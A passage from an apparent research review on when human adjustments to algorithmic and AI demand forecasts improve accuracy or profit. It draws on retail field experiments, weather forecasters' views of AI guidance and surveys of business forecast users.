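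*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a large field experiment at a chain that sells car parts. An algorithm decided how much stock to hold, using a demand forecast as one of its inputs. The merchants, who manage the product range, could override that forecast for some products but not for others. Allowing overrides raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

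An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that overrides instead reduced profitability by 5.77%. Those merchants overrode the decisions of the company's software, while merchants in the later experiment changed a forecast and left the stock decision to the algorithm. The later approach may work better because merchants can know something about demand without being good at deciding how much stock to hold. But the experiments may have differed in other ways too, so they don't prove this.

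Both experiments found that merchants did well with products in their growth stage, while the results from China showed that human involvement was harmful for new products. These findings may not conflict, because "growth" and "launched less than six months ago" are different categories, and a part whose sales are growing may already have a useful history. Until someone tests the same categories in both settings, a company would be unwise to copy a rule about new products from either.

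The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants and shows how the overrides made forecasts more accurate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and $\eta$ the merchant's change. The override changes the variance of the error by

$$\operatorname{var}(\eta) + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

The variance term is the noise that any change adds. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the sum was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768, so the useful part of the changes was much larger than the noise. The merchants barely changed the average bias.

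By the same figures, the merchants' changes were slightly too large on average. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, so when a merchant changed a forecast by 10 units, about 8.7 of those units were justified on average. The break-even point is 5 units, as it is for a single adjustment. Shrinking the merchants' changes would therefore have gained the company very little, although correcting planners' adjustments worked well in the records that Fildes and colleagues studied.

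### Why accuracy and profit can differ

Overrides barely changed the average accuracy of forecasts for established products. The appendix reports results for these products split by gross margin, meaning unit sales multiplied by the profit on each unit.

| Established products | Effect of overrides on squared error | Effect of overrides on profit |
|---|---|---|
| High margin | −0.55 | +0.118 |
| Low margin | +0.53 | −0.008 |

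The errors are scaled by the number of stores, and the profits are in standard deviations. Only the profit gain on high-margin products is statistically clear, and neither change in error is significant at the 5% level. But the pattern shows how an average can mislead, since accuracy improves on one half of the products and worsens on the other, and the two changes cancel out. Profit still rises because the high-margin half affects it much more.

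The merchants overrode forecasts for about 80% of established products in both halves, but made larger changes to the high-margin ones. Across the whole experiment, the top tenth of products by gross margin accounted for 66% of the total benefit and the top fifth for 97%. In the second, third and fourth tenths from the bottom, overrides seem to have reduced profit. Allowing overrides only for the top 30% would have given the company about 7% more benefit than allowing them for all products, with far fewer products to review. The rule would probably do a little worse on new data, because it was derived from the same results used to evaluate it.

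A better forecast can also leave profit unchanged. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) argues that a better prediction improves operations only if it changes a decision and its consequences. If iced tea comes in cases of 24, a shop has to order five cases whether the forecast is 100 bottles or 115, so the more accurate forecast adds nothing to its profit.

Planners sometimes aim for profit when their company thinks they are aiming for accuracy. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of forecasters thought that a forecast that was too low cost more than one that was too high. Their own laboratory experiment involved 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. They were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions if the company had a high target for avoiding empty shelves. That target should affect how much stock a company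 orders, but not how much it expects to sell.

Some of the large increases that look like poor forecasts in company records may therefore really be orders for extra stock. If the ordering system also adds safety stock, the company ends up with too much. If it doesn't, a supervisor who rejects every increase because past increases usually made the forecast less accurate could leave the shelves empty. Guidance should therefore show a record of accuracy to supervisors who choose a forecast, and a record of profit to those who in effect decide how much to order.

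### Field tests of what people see

The company experiments so far varied how much say people had, not the guidance they saw. The fashion retailer Zara changed what managers saw in the software that recommends prices for its clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven sales campaigns there. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010 managers too often ignored the recommendations. They kept watching how fast the stock was selling, although their goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the shops, the probability that managers would reject the recommended price rose by 2.3% for each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock.

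Zara then changed the screen to show the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. Later it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a given figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, managers of franchised shops followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

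This evidence concerns visual prominence and interpretation, not the gap between two improvement probabilities. It suggests that a prominent figure can still be useless to people who have nothing to compare it with. An improvement probability has a natural reference point at 50%, but a hurried supervisor may not think of it and may take 45% for a respectable score. Zara did not assign the new screens at random, so the researchers inferred the screens' effect by comparing changes over time between groups of managers.

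*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at another fashion company, where staff decided how many products to send to each shop. The experiment compared an algorithm that staff could interpret with one they could not. The two algorithms performed about equally well. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable algorithm and made better decisions with it.

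Interviews with 14 employees suggested two explanations. Those who could see how the algorithm worked overestimated their understanding of it and rejected good recommendations. Employees also trusted the uninterpretable algorithm more because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

There appears to be no published field experiment that randomly varied the salience or detail of improvement probabilities shown to supervisors of demand forecasts. The laboratory experiments by Khosrowabadi and colleagues remain the most direct evidence. Large randomised tests with working forecasters are possible. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) tested interventions on the sales forecasts of over 6,000 American firms, but those firms had no AI forecast to accept or override. A company testing guidance on its own supervisors would do best to give each supervisor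 a single version, because someone who learns from the detailed figures will still remember them when later shown the simple version.

### How improvement rates go out of date

An improvement probability measures how often past planners' revisions made an earlier model's forecasts more accurate. The 30 million grocery forecasts date from 2019, and AI forecasting has improved since. Revisions are less likely to help when the model is better, even if the planners are just as skilled as before.

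A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the errors of the AI forecast and of the revision are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_R$. The probability that the revision is closer to actual sales is then

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{s_A}{s_R}\right)$$

| Improvement probability in the old record | After the AI's typical error falls by 20% | After it falls by 50% |
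|---|---|---|
| 55% | 48% | 34% |
| 60% | 53% | 38% |
| 75% | 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 88% | 80% |

After only a modest improvement in the AI system, a supervisor who still relies on the old 55% figure will accept revisions that usually make the forecast worse. The old 75% figure is also outdated, but it still leads to the right choice even when the AI's error has halved. Figures far from 50% therefore stay useful for longer, a practical advantage of salient guidance that a short experiment would miss. Advice to keep the AI forecast remains safe if the model improves but becomes risky if it gets worse, for example after a sudden change in the market.

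The formula probably overstates the fall in most companies, because planners usually start from the AI forecast, so a better forecast also improves their revisions. In other cases it may understate the fall. For example, if the new model has access to the school calendar, an increase for a sports day that used to improve the forecast now counts the event twice.

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made smaller adjustments as an algorithm improved, but they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, which the researchers attribute to higher expectations. In the field, people made significantly larger adjustments to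 the AI forecasts than to the traditional ones.

The retailer changed its model and the label at the same time, so the field data alone can't show which change planners were reacting to. Either way, the adjustments they made afterward were different from those in the old record. A planner who raised a forecast by 30% before the change might have heard about a promotion, while one who did so afterward might have been reacting to a week of poor forecasts from the AI system.

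Strong reactions to recent results are sometimes justified. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could change the stock orders recommended by a language model, and their changes improved the results. The changes often became larger just after a jump in demand. People also ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. A jump in demand is a good reason to change a forecast if demand really has shifted and the model has not yet adjusted, whereas a large recent error seemed to be a poor reason in the company records. How often such changes help depends on how quickly the model adapts, so it will also vary between models.

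A company that installs a new model can estimate new rates before planners have adjusted any of its forecasts. It can run the model on past weeks, using only the data available at the time, and check how often the planners' old revisions would have beaten it. These estimates are only a starting point, because planners who had seen the new forecasts might have revised them differently. The company also has to repeat the check if it keeps retraining the model. *Phorecaster365* describes a similar trade-off in testing, where freezing the model keeps the evaluation clean but prevents the model from learning from the most recent data.

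Guidance can also make its own figures out of date. If supervisors reject most increases because only 40% of them have helped, planners may stop proposing the ones they are unsure about. The remaining increases will be better, perhaps helping 60% of the time, but the guidance will still recommend rejection until someone updates it. To notice the change, the company has to score rejected revisions as well as accepted ones. If planners stop proposing increases altogether, the company will have no new data with which to update the 40% figure.

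A language-model agent may also replace the planner. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent revises the first forecast within set limits and gives evidence for each change. A supervisor could see the same two numbers on the same screen, 100 and 130, with neither produced by a person. Improvement probabilities based on years of human adjustments would not be a reliable guide to the agent's adjustments, so the company would have to count again how often adjustments improve the forecast.

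## What forecasters say they need

Company records show which changes to a forecast helped, but not what people wanted to know before making them or what they hoped to achieve. Researchers have to ask people about that, and some of the fullest answers come from weather forecasters, who decide on every shift how closely to follow a computer's forecast.

### What weather forecasters ask for

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters who had worked at the US National Weather Service (NWS) for a median of 16 years. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes. In weather forecasting, "guidance" means the output of a model, or any other tool that a forecaster consults. The AI forecast is therefore itself guidance, while an improvement probability is information about whether to rely on that forecast.

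Each forecaster examined one of two AI products still in development. Nine saw a neural network that estimated whether a storm would be a supercell (a powerful rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Seven saw a random forest that estimated the chance of hail at least 2.5 centimetres across. Both made predictions up to 36 hours ahead.

Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 features of a forecasting product as essential, useful or unnecessary. They did this twice, once for learning a new product and once for using it on shift. At least half of them called these essential:

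| When | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Both learning and using | Its accuracy record, alone and against other models; its typical failures; its input variables; the inputs behind a particular prediction; a way to explore the output; a comparison with observed weather |
| Learning only | Why it works or fails; how it produces its output; its training data; its predictions for past cases |
| Using only | Similar models' predictions for the same time; how its own prediction has changed between runs |

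The forecasters wanted most of the background before the storm season and mainly comparisons during it. They also complained that they already had too much to look at. A supervisor with 200 products to review might likewise do best to study the full table of improvement probabilities in training, then see only the relevant row beside each pair of forecasts.

The forecasters wanted to know about failures for a practical reason. One described building a catalogue, from memory, of which models do better in which kinds of weather. This resembles a record split by type of adjustment, though it relies on the forecaster's recall.

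Forecasters also wanted to try a product themselves on several cases before relying on it. This teaches them how the product behaves, but several cases are too few to show how accurate it is. One forecaster mentioned a better method, which is to check after an event whether a new tool would have helped. With an archive of past predictions, a forecaster could do this for dozens of storms without waiting for new ones.

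The 16 forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to know about a model's workings. One was ready to adopt any model that performed well without knowing what was in it, while another distrusted black boxes before understanding them and seeing them in action. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, found the same division among 29 forecasters, but the 29 included these 16, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

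Several of the 29 also believed that AI models keep learning from their mistakes after release. Most don't, because developers usually train a model once and perhaps retrain it from time to time. A forecaster who believes a model keeps learning may assume it has already corrected last month's error and start relying on it again too early. The date of the last retraining would be useful even to people who might never think to ask for it.

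### Why higher trust is weak evidence

During the interviews, the forecasters read about six aspects of the product and judged whether each made it more or less trustworthy. Fourteen of the 16 said the accuracy record made it more trustworthy, and 11 said the same of information about the developers. Cains and colleagues' figures for all six aspects add up to 71 judgments of "more trustworthy", 20 of "no impact" and 3 of "less trustworthy". Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 ranged from 2 to 8 at the start, when three people declined to give one, and from 3.5 to 9 at the end.

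The interviews show that the forecasters liked receiving the information, but not that it helped them tell a good product from a bad one, because none of them saw a version with a poor record or unsuitable training data. A fair test would give some forecasters a weak model, described just as fully, and check whether their ratings fell. The interviews also measured perceived trustworthiness rather than decisions. One forecaster raised the rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further.

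The label "AI" seems to have mattered little. Some of the forecasters read about "AI" guidance and others about "new guidance", with the same technical details, and their assessments did not differ meaningfully. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* likewise reports few differences in how people surveyed at a forecasting experiment in 2021 judged machine-learning products and other kinds. But working forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably over what makes a new product succeed. Developers who design a screen around what they would want to see may therefore choose the wrong things to show forecasters.

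All these answers date from 2021 to 2023, and attitudes were already changing. In the early interviews by Wirz and colleagues, nobody who saw the unlabelled version realised it was AI, but many in the later interviews did. Later interviewees also had more hands-on experience and more reservations. Forecasters who work with the much stronger models of 2026 may have different priorities, though presumably they would still want to know when a model fails.

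### What business users say

The weather forecasters were assessing products they might use, whereas Gönül (2007), in *User Perspective in Judgmental Adjustments*, surveyed 124 people in Turkey who already used financial forecasts at work, most often exchange-rate forecasts. Nearly two thirds were owners, chief executives or board members, so many had the final say. Gönül recruited them through personal contacts and then through participants' own contacts, so the percentages may not hold for Turkish companies in general.

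Respondents rated what they expected of a forecast on a scale from 1 to 7. Timeliness scored 6.44, a sound and justifiable basis 6.43, the smallest possible error 6.38, and alternative scenarios 6.02. A reasonable cost scored lowest, at 5.42. It is hard to infer priorities from these ratings because respondents could agree with everything. They even gave 5.83 to the statement that an error need only be tolerable, not the smallest possible. Asking them to choose, for example between a more detailed forecast on Friday and a simpler one on Wednesday, would have revealed more about their priorities.

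About three in ten respondents had a colleague who checked the forecasts they had adjusted. These checkers are the survey's closest equivalent to supervisors, though they could also change the forecast again. Of 40 checkers, 33 asked for an explanation of the adjustment at least sometimes, and 36 had access to the original forecast at least sometimes. Önkal and colleagues wrote that companies very rarely record the reasons for adjustments. If both observations are typical, planners often give their reasons, but companies don't keep them and so can't find out which kinds of reason lead to better forecasts.

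Gönül also asked how important various reasons were for leaving a forecast alone or adjusting it. Many of the reasons came in matching pairs.

| Reason for leaving it alone / for adjusting it | Leaving alone | Adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking the knowledge to adjust / wanting to add one's own | 4.48 | 5.15 |
| Well-known source / barely known source | 5.49 | 4.29 |
| Objective source / biased source | 5.69 | 5.03 |
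| Persuasive methods / unpersuasive methods | 5.81 | 5.55 |
| Persuasive presentation and wording / unpersuasive | 5.69 | 5.46 |
| Persuasive explanation / unpersuasive explanation | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Avoiding responsibility / taking control and responsibility | 3.97 | 5.33 |

Presentation and wording scored almost as high as methods, which is worrying now that anyone can have a language model polish their writing. The survey did not list the source's past accuracy as a reason, so it can't show whether a good record would have mattered more.

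### Motives other than accuracy

Respondents rated taking control of a forecast (5.33) about as high as a motive as reflecting new information in it (5.30). New information is the main justification for letting people override an AI forecast, because it can make the forecast more accurate. The wish for control has no such connection with accuracy, but the questionnaire combined it with taking responsibility, so some respondents may have meant that they would have to answer for the result. The wish for control was strongest among chief executives and board members (6.10) and weakest among ordinary staff (3.90), although only ten ordinary staff were included.

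Persuasion is another motive. In Gönül's survey, 85.5% of respondents believed that adjusting a forecast makes it more persuasive at least occasionally. A planner might therefore change a number so that colleagues will accept it.

People may also intervene to show that their job is necessary. Petropoulos and colleagues list this among the reasons for adjusting, but Gönül's survey did not offer it as an answer, and few people would be likely to admit to it. The weather forecasters talked openly about the fear that AI would replace them, but said their duty to protect life and property mattered more to them. Wirz and colleagues warn that participants may not have felt comfortable voicing opposition to AI in front of the researchers. The fear of replacement is also not evidence that anyone changed a forecast because of it.

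An accuracy record can reduce such interventions only if they cost enough accuracy. Suppose that every adjustment moves the forecast either 10 bottles closer to actual sales or 10 bottles further away, and let $p$ be the improvement probability. The average cost of adjusting, in bottles of extra error, is

$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10(1-2p)$$

A planner who would accept 3 extra bottles of error to feel in control will adjust whenever $p$ is above 35%. Learning that such adjustments help 45% of the time won't change this, because they add only 1 bottle of error on average. If the figure is 10%, they add 8 bottles, and the planner should stop. Salience therefore has a use here that it lacks for someone who cares only about accuracy, since a figure far below one half can outweigh the wish to feel in control. A planner who ignores a figure of 45% may also have understood it fully.

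The survey contains some indirect evidence on how a record of past results affects forecasters. Only 35.5% of respondents received any feedback on their forecasts, although 87% believed that adjustments improve accuracy at least occasionally. Those who received feedback attached less importance than the others to a well-known source (4.95 against 5.79) and to unpersuasive presentation (4.72 against 5.86). Gönül reports no such difference for the wish for control. Feedback was also more common among frequent adjusters (49%) than among rare ones (24%). Feedback was not randomly assigned, so people who adjust a lot may be keener to check the results. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a record makes people rely less on reputation and presentation without making them less eager to intervene.

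A company can also change planners' incentive to adjust forecasts. A planner who leaves a forecast alone scores zero on forecast value added, even when any change would have made the forecast worse. If managers read zero as "contributed nothing", the planner has a reason to adjust. Measuring the share of correct decisions instead would give planners credit for correctly leaving a forecast alone.

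### When wishes and behaviour differ

A field trial with weather forecasters lets us compare what people said about an AI product with what they did. In *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned forecasters and researchers to two groups on each day of a five-week experiment. Both groups used an advanced storm model to forecast tornadoes, hail and damaging wind over one-hour periods, and one group also had machine-learning predictions based on that model.

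NWS forecasters with the extra predictions made better forecasts. On one measure of how well their probabilities picked out the areas with severe weather, they scored 20% to 25% higher for hail and wind. Most of them said the predictions had improved their confidence, but their confidence ratings were not significantly higher than those of the group without the predictions. Forecasters with the predictions also reported looking at more of the other products, perhaps to check anything unexpected, although the researchers had expected them to look at fewer. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from that extra checking.

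The group could also click on a storm to see an explanatory graphic, which showed five inputs and how their values compared with those of past severe storms. Most participants rated these graphics at least somewhat useful, but many also said they had barely used them or not used them at all, and some found that they added to an overload of information. Flora and colleagues asked whether the graphics should show the same inputs for every storm or inputs chosen for each storm, and the second option was the most popular.

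The forecasters had only a few days to learn the system, and might have used the explanations more with practice. The trial can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's forecasts, because everyone who had them also had the new predictions. Testing that would require giving both groups the predictions and only one group the explanations.

Forecasters' approval is no better a guide to what helps them than their requests for detail. Feddersen's participants were most satisfied with the display that explained least. In a 2011 experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, students found a ban on small adjustments more acceptable than advice, although the ban did harm and the advice did not.

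Forecasters are still the best people to ask about gaps in the information they have, such as a kind of storm or promotion that the model handles badly. A designer could get more useful answers by having a supervisor choose between two past forecasts and asking what they would need to see to choose the other. If the supervisor names something specific, such as the planner's record in promotion weeks, the company can add it for half of its supervisors and compare their choices with those of the rest. If nothing would change the supervisor's mind, adding detail to that screen will only make it take longer to read.
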